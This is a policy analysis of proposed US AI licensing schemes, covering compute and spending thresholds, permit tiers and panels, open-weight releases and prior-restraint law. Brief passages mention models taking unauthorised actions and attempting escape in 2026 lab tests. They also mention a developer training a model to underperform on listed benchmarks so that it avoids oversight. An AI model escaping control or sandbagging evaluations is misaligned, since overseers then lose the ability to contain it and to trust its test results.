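The 2024 model bill also has four tiers, but its compute threshold separates only the two lowest. *RTFB*, a clause-by-clause review by the blogger thezvi, quotes the bill's definitions. A Tier 1, or low-concern, system has no capabilities that are likely to pose major security risks. Initially, this means any system whose final training run used less than 10²⁴ FLOP. A system at or above that threshold is Tier 2, or medium-concern, unless it meets the criteria for a higher tier. thezvi thought the threshold should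 have been higher.

Systems would need a permit from Tier 3 (high concern) upward. Tier 3 covers systems with at least one capability that could pose major security risks. It also covers systems with capabilities at or very near the frontier, because nobody yet fully understands the threats they pose. Developers of Tier 2 systems would have to test them every month. If a system scored 80 percent on any of the benchmarks listed in the bill, it would move into Tier 3, and its developer would have to stop training and report the result. Tier 4 covers systems of extremely high concern, which would need still more safeguards.

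The frontier clause would not need revising as models improve. The developer of the leading model needs a permit, however little compute the model took, and a new model of average ability is not covered. But "very near the frontier" could mean the best three models or the best thirty, and a developer would have to guess where a model will rank before training it. The phrase "final training run" is also unclear. Developers now train a model in several stages, and they use more compute on experiments and on generating training text with other models. A narrow reading would exclude much of this.

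The 2025 model bill covers far fewer companies. According to the Center for AI Policy (2025), it applies only to the largest general-purpose systems. It exempts developers that spend less than $1 billion on training and developers of narrow AI with limited applications.

A dollar threshold can be converted only roughly into compute. If an hour on an H100 costs $2, $1 billion pays for about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 40 percent utilisation, or 700 times the 2024 bill's lowest compute threshold. In a single year, CAIP's proposal went from a bill that could cover well-funded start-ups to one aimed at a handful of very large firms.

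### ControlAI's licences and bans

ControlAI would require a licence for any training run above 10²⁵ FLOP, and another for any cloud provider or data centre operating above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. A company that builds an application on a licensed model would also need an application licence, and would have to declare the application's purposes and the sectors where people would use it. This is meant to stop a developer from getting a dangerous general-purpose model approved for one narrow use and thereby escaping the rules for other sectors.

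The data-centre threshold is low, at about 100 H100s running at peak speed, which a university or small start-up might own. A cluster just below the threshold would need almost 17 years to repeat GPT-4's training at 40 percent utilisation. A threshold based on the 18-month target in Gladstone's example would permit about eleven times as many chips. The lower threshold gives some protection against better algorithms and against people who link several small clusters, but it would also require many operators with no connection to frontier AI to get a licence.

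ControlAI also wants the regulator to prohibit anyone from building a model of any size that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, can escape its designated environment, or can improve or develop other AI systems. The models that took unauthorised actions during tests at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 might have broken the rule against escape.

A ban of this kind doesn't depend on a compute estimate, but officials can enforce it only after someone has noticed the ability, which may not happen until after release. The wording is also loose. Read literally, the ban on AI that improves AI would cover a coding assistant that helps a lab's engineers with their next model. Another clause forbids certain systems "unless a robust safety case cannot be made" for them, the reverse of what ControlAI must have intended.

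### GPT-4 and Grok 4 under each test

GPT-4, released in March 2023, and Grok 4 illustrate how far apart the proposals are. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and Grok 4's at about 5 × 10²⁶.

For comparison, three existing laws impose duties on developers without requiring a permit. The EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. *Beyond FLOPs*, by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, two lawyers at Cravath, reports that California and New York both set their threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ FLOP. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, counts a model as frontier only if the compute also cost more than $100 million.

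| Test | GPT-4 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gladstone's example tiers | Tier 4: no development | Tier 4: no development |
| 2024 model bill | Tier 3 or higher for a new model of this kind in 2024: permits | Tier 3 or higher: permits |
| 2025 model bill | Probably exempt | Depends on what counts as training spending |
| ControlAI | Training licence | Training licence |
| EU AI Act | Above the line | Above the line |
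| California and New York | Below the line | Above the line |

The 2024 bill exempts existing systems, so OpenAI could have kept GPT-4. An equally capable new model would have needed permits that year because GPT-4 was still among the best models available.

The result under the 2025 bill depends on which costs are counted. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, and nothing suggests that it cost close to $1 billion. Grok 4's compute would cost about $700 million at $2 per chip-hour, so that run alone would also fall below the limit. But CAIP's exemption is based on what a developer spends on training. If this includes experiments, failed runs and earlier models, xAI had almost certainly passed $1 billion. A statute would have to define which costs count and over what period.

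Gladstone's example treats the two models alike, although Grok 4 took about 25 times as much compute. The critic who debated the figures with Harris wanted much higher thresholds, with Tier 3 starting at 10²⁵ FLOP or, more realistically, 10²⁶, and the ban no lower than 10²⁷. Under those thresholds, xAI could have built Grok 4 with permission.

### How compute thresholds age

Compute thresholds age because better algorithms and data keep reducing the compute that a given ability requires. Estimates of the rate vary, but a common one is that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls to a third each year. After *t* years, a model that once took *C* FLOP would then take

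*C* ÷ 3ᵗ

If efficiency improves threefold each year, the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of about 22 over the roughly 2.8 years between Gladstone's report of February 2024 and December 2026. A model that took 10²⁵ FLOP at the start would take about 5 × 10²³ at the end, so a developer could match the ability of a prohibited Tier 4 model with the compute of a Tier 2 model. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, the factor is about 150 and the model would take about 7 × 10²² FLOP, which is below Tier 2. The compute needed for a given ability drops by one tier about every 25 months at the slower rate and about every 15 months at the faster rate.

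The MMLU test is a partial safeguard. It would still move the model trained with 5 × 10²³ FLOP into Tier 3, because developers of Tier 2 models have to run the test. The developer of a model trained with 7 × 10²² FLOP would not have to run it.

Microsoft came close to this case within two months of Gladstone's report. In April 2024 it described Phi-3-small, a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 4.8 trillion tokens, which took about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. Phi-3-small scored about 75 percent on MMLU, more than GPT-3.5 had with over ten times the compute. The smaller Phi-3-mini took about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP and scored 69 percent, which would have left it in Tier 1. Microsoft trained both partly on synthetic text from other language models. MMLU tests textbook knowledge, so the scores probably overstate how close these models were to larger ones in other respects. It is also unclear whether the compute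 needed for dangerous abilities falls as fast as the compute needed for general performance.

Gladstone anticipated this problem. According to TIME, its report says the new agency could explore blocking publication of research that makes algorithms more efficient, but concedes that this might harm the US industry and prove unfeasible. One of the report's examples, FlashAttention, speeds up a central calculation in language models and came out of university research, so controls on such work would reach far beyond the frontier labs.

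### Harmless models, efficient models and gaming

Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn argue that a compute threshold will always cover some low-risk models and miss some high-risk ones. Meta's Llama 3.1 is a good test of the first claim. Its largest version took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly four times the 10²⁵ FLOP at which Gladstone's example forbids development. Meta published the weights in July 2024, and no known catastrophe has followed. This is evidence against a ban at that level, though it doesn't prove that Meta's decision was prudent given what it knew at the time.

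Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) at the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, defend thresholds in their *comments on the Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, noting that a speed limit of 65 miles per hour is arbitrary too. They recommend compute as a first filter and capability tests as a second step, since the tests track risk more closely. If a threshold only decides which models need a closer look, a developer whose model is wrongly flagged pays only for some tests. The 2024 model bill uses this two-step approach between Tier 2 and Tier 3. In Gladstone's Tier 4, however, compute alone decides the classification, and the developer of a harmless model would have no second step. The EU, by contrast, lets a developer above the threshold argue that its model poses no systemic risk.

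A training-compute threshold can miss capable models that are trained efficiently. In a mixture-of-experts model, only some of the parameters work on each token, so training takes less compute than the model's full size suggests. The Chinese company DeepSeek used this design for DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. That works out to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of ControlAI's training threshold. DeepSeek nevertheless reported results close to those of the leading American models. An American developer of such a model would not have needed a training licence from ControlAI's regulator. Under the 2024 model bill, the model would have started in Tier 2, and the monthly tests would probably have moved it to Tier 3.

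Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn give further examples. Distillation, which trains a model on another model's output, can reproduce powerful abilities with a fraction of the compute. Griffin, an experimental design from Google DeepMind, performed about as well as standard language models after training on less than a sixth of the tokens. Weil and colleagues accept that such techniques can make thresholds obsolete but think compute still correlates strongly with advanced abilities. Even when developers let their models compute for longer before answering, a model with more training tends to do better in the same amount of time.

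A threshold also gives developers a reason to change what they build. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn worry that some will stop training just below it and release models that are more error-prone and biased as a result. Weil and colleagues reply that training compute is difficult to circumvent. Both can be right, because a company can't easily hide a huge training run but can choose a smaller one. The incentive to do so is probably strongest for firms slightly behind the frontier, since a leading lab that stopped at 10²⁵ FLOP would fall far behind its competitors. A legal limit would also make compute-saving research more valuable, and success in that research would make the limit obsolete sooner.

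Under the 2024 model bill, a developer that wanted to avoid permits would try to score below 80 percent on the benchmarks, whereas companies normally want high scores and advertise them. The developer would run the monthly tests itself, and it could train the model to do badly on the listed questions while leaving the dangerous ability intact. Someone outside the company would have to check the scores, preferably with questions the developer had not seen.

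### Who can move the line, and in which direction

Many of these objections are weaker if an agency can revise the threshold. Weil and colleagues call updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy and expect any law without it to stop covering the right systems. They note that the final draft of SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, allowed updates to its thresholds only for inflation.

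TIME reports that under Gladstone's proposal, the agency could raise the limit once developers had sufficiently proven that the most advanced models were safe, and lower it if someone found dangerous capabilities in existing models.

The 2024 model bill is less even-handed. By 1 September each year, the head of the agency would have to review the thresholds for high-concern systems and correct any that were inadequate. thezvi objected that the agency head should also have to consider whether each threshold is still necessary. The agency head might be able to relax a threshold under the bill's general power to update technical definitions, but the yearly review would not require it. ControlAI would give the job to an AI Security Board of experts, without favouring tighter or looser thresholds.

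Revising the threshold also takes time. If a new rule takes 18 months and efficiency improves threefold each year, the threshold in the first draft will be about five times too high when the rule takes effect. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, it will be about fifteen times too high. An agency could write a yearly reduction into the rule, but it would then have to predict the rate of progress.

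Repeatedly lowering the threshold to keep covering the same level of ability would eventually subject even hobbyists to federal rules. At the threefold annual rate, the 2024 bill's threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 4 × 10²¹ after five years, and a single H100 could complete that much training in about four months. The alternative is to accept that abilities which once needed permission will become freely available, and rely on other defences. That may be tolerable for ordinary chatbots, but it would be dangerous for a model that can design a pandemic pathogen.

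Weil and colleagues take seriously the concern that an agency will keep expanding what it regulates. They suggest a statutory clause under which updates could cover only the most advanced models, or models that materially increase a named risk. Reviews should follow a predictable timetable, and the agency could exempt a model from the requirements after months of use without serious trouble. An exemption like this would be a useful addition to the 2024 model bill, whose thresholds otherwise tend to move in one direction.

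### Triggers based on the company

A government could instead decide which companies to supervise, rather than judging each model by its compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan's case for regulating organisations supports this approach. A company-based trigger would also cover a developer's distilled copies of its own models and remove the incentive to keep each model just under a compute limit. Universities and small start-ups would stay outside the rules even if better algorithms let them train more capable models.

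Legislators have begun to use company size as a criterion. California's law places extra duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that a House draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, uses the same figure.

Revenue is easy to verify but can miss important AI companies. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised billions of dollars by 2025 without selling a product. Spending is closer to what a regulator wants to know. *The Frontier Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) counts money paid for AI development, training, modification, security and evaluation, regardless of how the company treats those costs in its accounts or for tax.

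A dollar threshold also becomes outdated. Suppose that each year the price of computing falls by 25% and algorithms become three times as efficient. The cost of a given ability would then fall by 75% a year, and a model that cost $1 billion in April 2025 would cost about $60 million two years later. The 2025 model bill would cover the first company to build such a model and exempt the companies that copied it. This is acceptable if the greatest danger comes from new abilities, but not if it comes from the spread of abilities already known to be dangerous.

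As of April 2025, Weil and colleagues preferred compute thresholds, combined with other measures, to company-level thresholds. In their view, the special risks come from the models, whose creators vary considerably. A bank and a frontier lab may have similar revenue but entirely different AI projects, so a company-based rule still needs some description of what the company builds. California's law uses a compute threshold to define frontier models and a revenue test to determine which developers have heavier duties.

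A licensing statute could similarly use spending to decide which companies must report to the agency, and capability tests to decide which of those companies' models need permission. A small firm that cheaply distilled a dangerous model would escape both requirements unless the statute also covered distilled copies, as New York's law does.

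## How a developer would get a permit

The 2024 model bill, as thezvi describes it, has the most detailed permit procedure of these designs. Suppose that in 2024 a mid-sized company wanted to train a general-purpose model with 10²⁶ FLOP and expected it to rank among the best in the world. The run would take 20,000 H100s just under five months and cost about $140 million, assuming 40 percent utilisation and $2 per chip-hour. The bill would class the model as high-concern because it would be so close to the frontier.

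### Four permits for one model

A developer would need separate permits for its hardware, for training, for possessing the weights and for deployment (making the model available to users). Each permit would be narrow, and a substantial change would require a new application.

| Permit | What it covers | When the company must apply again |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | One particular collection of chips | It substantially changes or adds to the chips |
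| Training | One system, with the features named in the application | It wants features that the application did not name |
| Model weights | Possession of one set of weights | It wants to hold any other set |
| Deployment | The final version of the model, for a stated group of users | It substantially changes the model or the group of users |

Separate permits make sense because the dangers arise at different points. The owner of a data centre may rent chips to someone dangerous without training anything itself, and a thief can take the weights of a model that its developer never meant to release. But separate permits would require a lot of paperwork for a product that changes constantly. thezvi could not tell what counts as a new "feature", so he asked Google's Gemini model. According to its answer, the term would cover customised chatbots built on top of the original, and perhaps even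 a new button for clearing the chat history, but not an increase in the model's speed, which thezvi considers more relevant to safety. Gemini's answer has no legal weight, but a company's lawyers would face the same uncertainty.

Permits for single models may also miss risks that come from combining components. Ball and Ramakrishnan note in a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper that powerful systems now link several models with other software and hardware. A company could therefore use parts the agency had approved to build a system that nobody had assessed. The 2024 bill partly addresses this at the deployment stage, when officials would consider how plug-ins and later modifications might add to the risk.

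The company could presumably apply for its hardware, training and weights permits together, but the deployment application would have to wait for the finished model. The agency would have 60 days to decide on each application, so two rounds of review could add four months to a five-month project even if the agency granted every permit. If the company had already rented its chips, leaving them idle during the first round would cost about $58 million.

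### How a panel would score the application

The head of the agency would appoint human officials called AI Judges. Three judges, chosen at random, would review each application with help from private technical evaluators. They could approve it, refuse it, ask for revisions or attach conditions. A company that lost could appeal to a permanent board, which could consider the case afresh, and then to the courts.

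thezvi thinks this is backwards. Criminal courts give defendants extra chances because convicting an innocent person is the mistake they most want to avoid. Here the worst mistake is to approve a dangerous model, yet the company gets several attempts. Jules Robins, another reader whom he quotes, took the opposite view of the structure, which he thought favoured refusal, and approved of it.

Random panels make it harder for a company to cultivate friendly officials, but they also reward persistence. Suppose a borderline model has a 40 percent chance of approval by any one panel. If the company could resubmit freely and the panels decided independently, its chance of at least one approval in three attempts would be

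1 − 0.6³ ≈ 78 percent

The agency could prevent this by sending a resubmitted application back to the original panel.

The judges would score each application against scoring rubrics that the agency would write and keep up to date. The bill lists what the rubrics must cover but sets no pass mark. The factors that apply to every permit include the applicant's plans for insurance and for detecting and reporting incidents, its record of forecasting its models' capabilities, and its "resources, abilities, reputation and willingness" to carry out its plans.

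For hardware, the judges would consider cybersecurity, protection against physical theft, and know-your-customer checks, in which a seller of computing verifies who is buying it. For weights, they would consider how dangerous the weights are, how well the holder prevents theft, whether it knows its customers' identities, and whether it limits access to people with their own permits.

The training criteria are more demanding. The company would have to state the greatest capabilities it intends the model to have and explain why those are safe. It would also have to provide a compute budget, a schedule, a theory that predicts how the model's abilities will develop, and a plan for what to do if the predictions failed, which could mean halting the run and telling the government. Other criteria cover unauthorised access, who receives which information during training, and protection against the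 model escaping, a risk that seems less far-fetched since the 2026 testing incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

Nobody has a reliable theory of the kind the bill asks for, because particular skills can appear abruptly, so a strict panel could refuse every applicant. It would be more useful for the panel to give applicants most of the credit for quickly noticing that a forecast is wrong and stopping.

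Before deployment, the judges would look for evidence that the model is "robustly aligned", meaning it keeps to its intended goals under all plausible conditions. The company would also need plans to trace the model's use, monitor it, shut it down if necessary, and keep later changes from making it more dangerous. It would have to prevent use in countries without adequate AI safety laws, a requirement thezvi thought unnecessary if the other precautions worked. The remaining criteria concern the harm the model could do, namely whether it could speed up AI research, survive or copy itself without human help, or assist with biological weapons and hacking.

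thezvi thought these were good questions but disliked turning the answers into points. Suppose the agency scored eight deployment criteria from 0 to 10 and set the pass mark at 60. A model with full marks on everything except weapons, where it scored zero, would get 70 points and pass. The agency could avoid this by requiring a minimum score on each criterion. thezvi would go further and turn many of the criteria into fixed requirements, so that a company knew in advance what it had to do.

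### Conditions, fees and the fast track

The agency could attach conditions to its approval. The bill lists outside audits, limits on compute, watermarks that identify the model's output as artificial, and penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break into the company's systems. The agency could also require insurance, which thezvi strongly supported. If the agency decided not to require one of the listed precautions, it would have to explain why.

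The company would pay an application fee, but the bill doesn't specify the amount. Research projects, open-source projects and fast-track applicants would be exempt from the fee, and small businesses would get support. Existing systems could stay in use without a permit, although a substantial update would presumably require one.

Developers of specialised tools could use the fast track, a form of less than two pages. The bill's examples include self-driving cars, navigation, fraud detection, weather and economic forecasting, recommendation engines, search engines and image generators. thezvi grew less comfortable as he read down the list, because safety depends on what the underlying model can do, whatever its owner says it is for. Robins similarly argued that training a model to predict supply and demand very well might require it to model much of the world, which would give it broad abilities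 despite its narrow stated purpose.

Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, attacked the bill's breadth in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI* (2024), writing that the agency would govern everything from weather forecasting to weapons. Green-Lowe replied in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* (2024) that the bill explicitly exempts benign systems such as weather models. Green-Lowe is closer to the truth in practice. Google DeepMind trained its weather model GraphCast on 32 chips for about four weeks, which comes to at most 2 percent of the bill's 10²⁴ FLOP threshold. But a specialised system that did reach the high-concern tier would still have to apply for permission, even if only through a fast-track form.

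It would be almost impossible to get a permit for some models, which the agency would class as "extremely high-concern" systems. The agency would have 12 months to define this class and 30 months to write the requirements for deploying systems in it. It would consider whether the design is fundamentally safe, whether mathematical proofs show that the system is aligned, and whether the system is inherently unable to help with weapons of mass destruction, copy itself or accelerate science to a dangerous degree. thezvi expected the answer to nearly all of these questions to be no, so he read the clause as a ban until the science improves. For up to 18 months, officials could also place a system in this class without having any rules for approving it.

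### Lighter duties for medium-concern models

The developer of a medium-concern model would have to register its training plan but would not need permission. The plan would state who would train the model, where, for what purpose, with which cloud services and with how much compute at most. Under the bill, the developer would also have to submit the model's final benchmark scores at this stage. thezvi found that strange because the model would not exist yet, though the drafters may have wanted a forecast.

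After that, the developer would run the monthly tests and stop training if the model reached 80 percent on a listed benchmark. Training with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP on 2,000 H100s takes about ten weeks, so the developer would test the model only twice before finishing it. A model that improved quickly could reach 80 percent in the last two weeks, after the second test. Tests at fixed fractions of the compute budget would catch this more reliably than monthly tests.

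A developer that reached the threshold would need permits for a model it had already partly trained. Its chips would then stand idle for up to 60 days, which would cost almost $6 million on top of a training run that costs about $7 million. Many small developers would probably abandon the run or apply for permits at the outset to avoid the risk.

### What the 2025 bill changes

Under the 2024 bill, an outside audit is one of the conditions officials may add, but the 2025 model bill would start the permit process with one. According to the Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025), independent private auditors would have to certify that a developer's safeguards are sufficient to prevent catastrophic outcomes. A new federal office, the Frontier AI Administration, would then review the audit and could require additional safeguards before issuing a deployment permit.

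The change reduces the agency's need for scarce experts, since its staff would check somebody else's assessment. A 2024 panel would also have used private evaluators, but officials would have run the assessment. The weak point is that an auditor whose income depends on AI companies has a reason to be lenient, as the credit rating agencies were before 2008. The government's review is useful only if officials can recognise a bad audit. Still, the power to withhold a permit gives this design a stronger sanction than the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Under that draft, licensed auditors would check whether companies follow their own safety frameworks, according to the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*.

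CAIP's announcement mentions permits only for deployment. For data centres, it describes minimum standards for physical security, cybersecurity and customer checks. If a company needs approval only at deployment, it avoids delays before training but may not learn of a problem until it has spent over $1 billion. A dangerous model could also do harm inside the company before anyone applied to release it, which was the argument for involving the government earlier.

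The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) called its new bill "relatively ambitious" for Congress in mid-2025 but close to the minimum that would give humanity a reasonable chance of survival. The group was still willing to have congressional offices work on only a small part of the bill.

### Gladstone's safeguards and ControlAI's licences

Gladstone says more about the purpose of its licences than about the paperwork. Harris and colleagues would have FAISA license both development and deployment. FAISA would base its safeguards, like its thresholds, on how much warning time contingency planners need. The security rules would presumably have to prevent model theft, which could cut that time short.

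thezvi, whose real name is Zvi Mowshowitz, also examined Gladstone's full report, in *On the Gladstone Report* (2024). As he describes the example regime, the heavy duties begin above the MMLU test of Tier 2. A Tier 3 developer needs approval to train and must meet safety and security requirements for training, monitoring and deployment, above all protection of the weights. A company planning the 10²⁶ FLOP model would fall into the forbidden Tier 4 and have nothing to apply for, whereas the 2024 bill would give it a hearing. By June 2024 Gladstone AI was calling on Congress only to "explore" licensing.

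The three licences ControlAI proposes carry different duties. A developer seeking a training licence would have to submit detailed plans for managing risk, including how it would shut down a system that proved unacceptably dangerous. Data centres would have to track their hardware and check their customers.

In a version written for governments generally, ControlAI adds that a developer's plans must match the commitments that leading AI companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The companies promised to set limits on the risks they would tolerate, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks within those limits. A licence would make this voluntary promise a legal condition. But each company wrote its own limits, so the regulator would still have to decide whether they were strict enough.

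The application licence would produce by far the most work. OpenAI said in November 2023 that two million developers were using its services. If one in a hundred of them built a distinct product, the agency would receive 20,000 applications from OpenAI's customers alone. Under ControlAI's proposal, the agency would automatically approve an application that is substantially similar to an existing one and brings no significant increase in capability. The agency could not function without that rule, and someone would have to check that developers were not describing large upgrades as small ones. A medical or financial product would still need approval from its own sector's regulator.

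### Whether an open-weight release could qualify

Open weights are hard to fit into any of these schemes, because a permit system depends on the holder keeping control of the model. The 2024 bill directs officials to weigh the risks and benefits of open-source frontier systems fairly. They should consider that a dangerous system might be impossible to withdraw, and that voluntary and transparent development benefits society. They may not approve or reject such a system automatically, and must evaluate it under the ordinary rubrics.

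thezvi thought those rubrics would decide the matter. Once the weights are public, the developer can't trace use, keep the model out of particular countries, control modifications or shut it down. Evidence of alignment is worth little too, because users can retrain the model to behave differently. An open release would fail on five of the eight deployment criteria. With the points system sketched above, it could score at most 30 out of 80. thezvi, who supports strict rules for dangerous models, considers this the right result and would rather the bill said so openly.

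The weights permit is an even larger obstacle. If possessing the weights requires a permit, and holders may share them only with other permit holders, then everyone who downloads the model needs a permit too. A company could share weights with a few approved laboratories, but it could not post them on a public website unless the agency made an exception.

Chilson also complained that open-source projects would have to verify and track all their users and make sure each has a "legitimate, pro-social interest". Green-Lowe called the claim about tracking false. He replied that open-source projects would pay no application fee and that regulators would have to apply the safety rules fairly to them. His reply doesn't address identity checks, and the rubrics give credit for knowing who the customers are. The bill may not strictly require every project to track its users, but a project that refused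 would lose points.

Even so, thezvi goes too far in concluding that no high-concern model could be safe to publish. A model can enter that tier by being near the frontier, even if nobody has found a dangerous ability in it. Some such models will turn out to be fairly harmless, especially a year later when better ones are available. When discussing Gladstone's plan, he accepts that if a clearly stronger model is already open, this is evidence that another open release would be safe. An agency could write that comparison into its rules. Below the high-concern tier, a developer could publish weights after registering and testing the model.

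Technical progress might also help. In 2025 researchers from EleutherAI, Britain's AI Security Institute and elsewhere removed text about biological threats from a model's training data. The model then resisted attempts to teach it the subject with up to 300 million tokens of additional training. However, the model was small, and it could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. The method therefore partly addresses the problem of retraining but not that of withdrawal.

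*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of open release that depend on demonstrated safety and the context of the risk. Developers could share more capable models when these conditions allow, and restrict them when there is a credible threat of misuse. However, developers cannot undo publication when the evidence changes.

The other designs leave less to case-by-case judgement. In Gladstone's example regime, a Tier 3 developer presumably could not publish weights, because it has to protect them. thezvi infers that Tier 1 models could be open and that the cutoff falls somewhere in Tier 2. ControlAI does not mention open weights, but a developer could hardly meet its requirement for shutdown procedures after publishing them. Anonymous users who modified the model would also be unlikely to apply for licences. The 2025 bill would not apply to most open models, because their developers spend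 less than $1 billion. For developers above that threshold, an auditor would have to certify that the safeguards still worked on other people's computers.

### Favouritism, wasted investment and incumbents

The word "reputation" in the scoring factors drew thezvi's sharpest criticism. A company could follow every rule and still fail because officials did not trust it. He thought the agency could refuse Elon Musk a permit on this basis, or shut out newcomers generally. Chilson also objected that the agency could attach arbitrary conditions to its permits.

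thezvi did not think fixed rules would solve the problem, however. A company that wants to evade a technical rule will usually find a way. If officials may not consider whether an applicant is acting in bad faith, they need rules strict enough to stop the worst applicant, and everyone else has to live with them. He was uncomfortable with both options. A reasonable compromise would be to replace reputation with things officials can document, such as past violations, late incident reports and whether the company kept its earlier promises. The random panels and the right to go to court would help too, provided that judges had to give written reasons.

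Events in 2026 complicate the objection, because the government exercised this kind of discretion without a permit law. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank close to the Democratic Party, reports that the Trump administration used export controls in June to force Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models out of public access, and calls the result "de facto licensing". According to another of its analyses, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, and Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. The think tank opposes the administration politically, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly confirmed the request. This kind of informal approval has no published rubric or three-judge panel. Officials could still abuse a statute with vague criteria, but a rejected company would have a formal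 decision to appeal.

Another worry is that a company may spend heavily on a model and then be refused permission to deploy it. In the example, the company would have spent about $140 million on chips alone before applying, without knowing which weakness might lead to a refusal. Drug companies accept worse odds, since only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials is approved. But they usually know what kind of trial the regulator expects, and patents protect the drugs that succeed.

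The training permit gives the company some protection, because officials would see its intended capabilities and safety plan before it had spent most of the money. The agency could strengthen this protection by agreeing in advance which tests the finished model must pass. It could not promise approval, since the tests might reveal something new. Chilson objects that if a model exceeded its developer's forecast, the agency could halt the research because the model was too competent. CAIP would presumably answer that an unexpected jump in ability is exactly the situation in which work should stop so that someone can examine the model.

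Licensing may also protect the companies already ahead. Large labs have lawyers, a record of forecasts and existing models that the 2024 bill lets them keep. A new company has none of these, and a fee exemption will not make up for a low score on reputation. The 2025 bill protects small firms better because most never reach its $1 billion threshold. It does less for a well-funded challenger that crosses the threshold for the first time and competes with labs whose auditors already know them.

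Industry positions don't settle who would gain. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic proposed in June 2026 that the government test models much as the Federal Aviation Administration tests aircraft, with the power to block or reverse deployments that fail. Eight days earlier, OpenAI had proposed an evaluator that could not block a deployment. Anthropic's plan would apply to Anthropic too, and OpenAI did not ask for a similar barrier, although it would also benefit from one that kept out newcomers. Both facts complicate the sceptical reading that Anthropic, as a leading company, is asking for protection from its rivals.

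### The prior-restraint objection

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the 2024 bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". thezvi quoted Duffield and complained that such critics say this about nearly every bill, but did not answer the legal point.

A prior restraint is a government order or licensing rule that stops people from speaking or publishing, unlike a fine or lawsuit that comes afterwards. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraints because the public never gets to hear what the government has suppressed. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. But the Court had suggested in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) that the government could stop someone from publishing the sailing dates of troop ships in wartime. In 1979 a federal judge barred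 a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about hydrogen bomb design, though the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

The First Amendment matters here only if the permits restrict speech. Requiring approval to sell a new aircraft doesn't, but software is harder to classify because people use code both to explain ideas and to make machines work. In *Bernstein* (1999), a panel of federal appeal judges held that requiring a licence to export encryption source code was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The full court withdrew that opinion in order to rehear the case, and the government then loosened its rules. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code. But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs,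 because the law was aimed at what the program did.

Legal scholars disagree about how this applies to AI. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argued in Lawfare in 2024 that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute model weights. Weights are long lists of numbers that mean little to people, unlike source code, which programmers read to learn from one another. A company that publishes weights to make a political or scientific point might have a stronger claim.

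Others have debated whether the First Amendment protects a model's output. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in 2023 that it probably does, mainly because users have rights to receive information and to use the tool in their own speech. On that view, a deployment permit could restrict the speech of millions of people. Peter Salib argued the opposite in a 2024 article, *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*. He thinks nobody communicates through a model's output in the sense that the Constitution protects, which would leave the government much freer to pass safety laws. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

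The four permits would therefore probably not be equally vulnerable in court. The hardware permit looks safest, because it concerns chips and their security. But regulating equipment can still violate the First Amendment. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on newspapers' paper and ink. A developer could make a similar argument against a training permit, and add that choosing how a model will answer questions resembles editing. The government would reply that it is concerned with theft, escape and weapons, regardless of the opinions the model expresses. A refusal to let a company publish weights is the most vulnerable to challenge, because it resembles both the encryption licences and a ban on publication.

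In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court upheld permits for large events in a public park, but said that even a neutral permit scheme needs adequate standards to guide officials and effective court review. A score for "reputation" would be hard to defend under that test. In a 1965 case about film censorship, the Court required censors to decide quickly and to go to court themselves if they wanted to ban a film. The 2024 bill allows 60 days for a decision and leaves it to the company to appeal.

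Duffield's "abjectly" is therefore too confident, and he overlooks the encryption licences of the 1990s when he claims that the scheme is unprecedented. Those licences are an awkward precedent for CAIP, however, because the *Bernstein* panel held that they were an unconstitutional prior restraint on speech. Congress could reduce the legal risk by removing the reputation score, writing narrow criteria for refusal and requiring the agency to justify any ban on publication promptly before a judge.

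## Inspection, chip tracking and penalties

A permit restrains a company only if officials can find out when it breaks the terms. Under the 2024 model bill, developers would supply much of the agency's information through training plans, monthly test scores, permit applications and incident reports, and a company that intends to cheat can falsify all of these. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight. It suggests audit trails that are hard to falsify, evidence from hardware, and protection for employees who can confirm or contradict their employer's claims.

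### Tracking the chips

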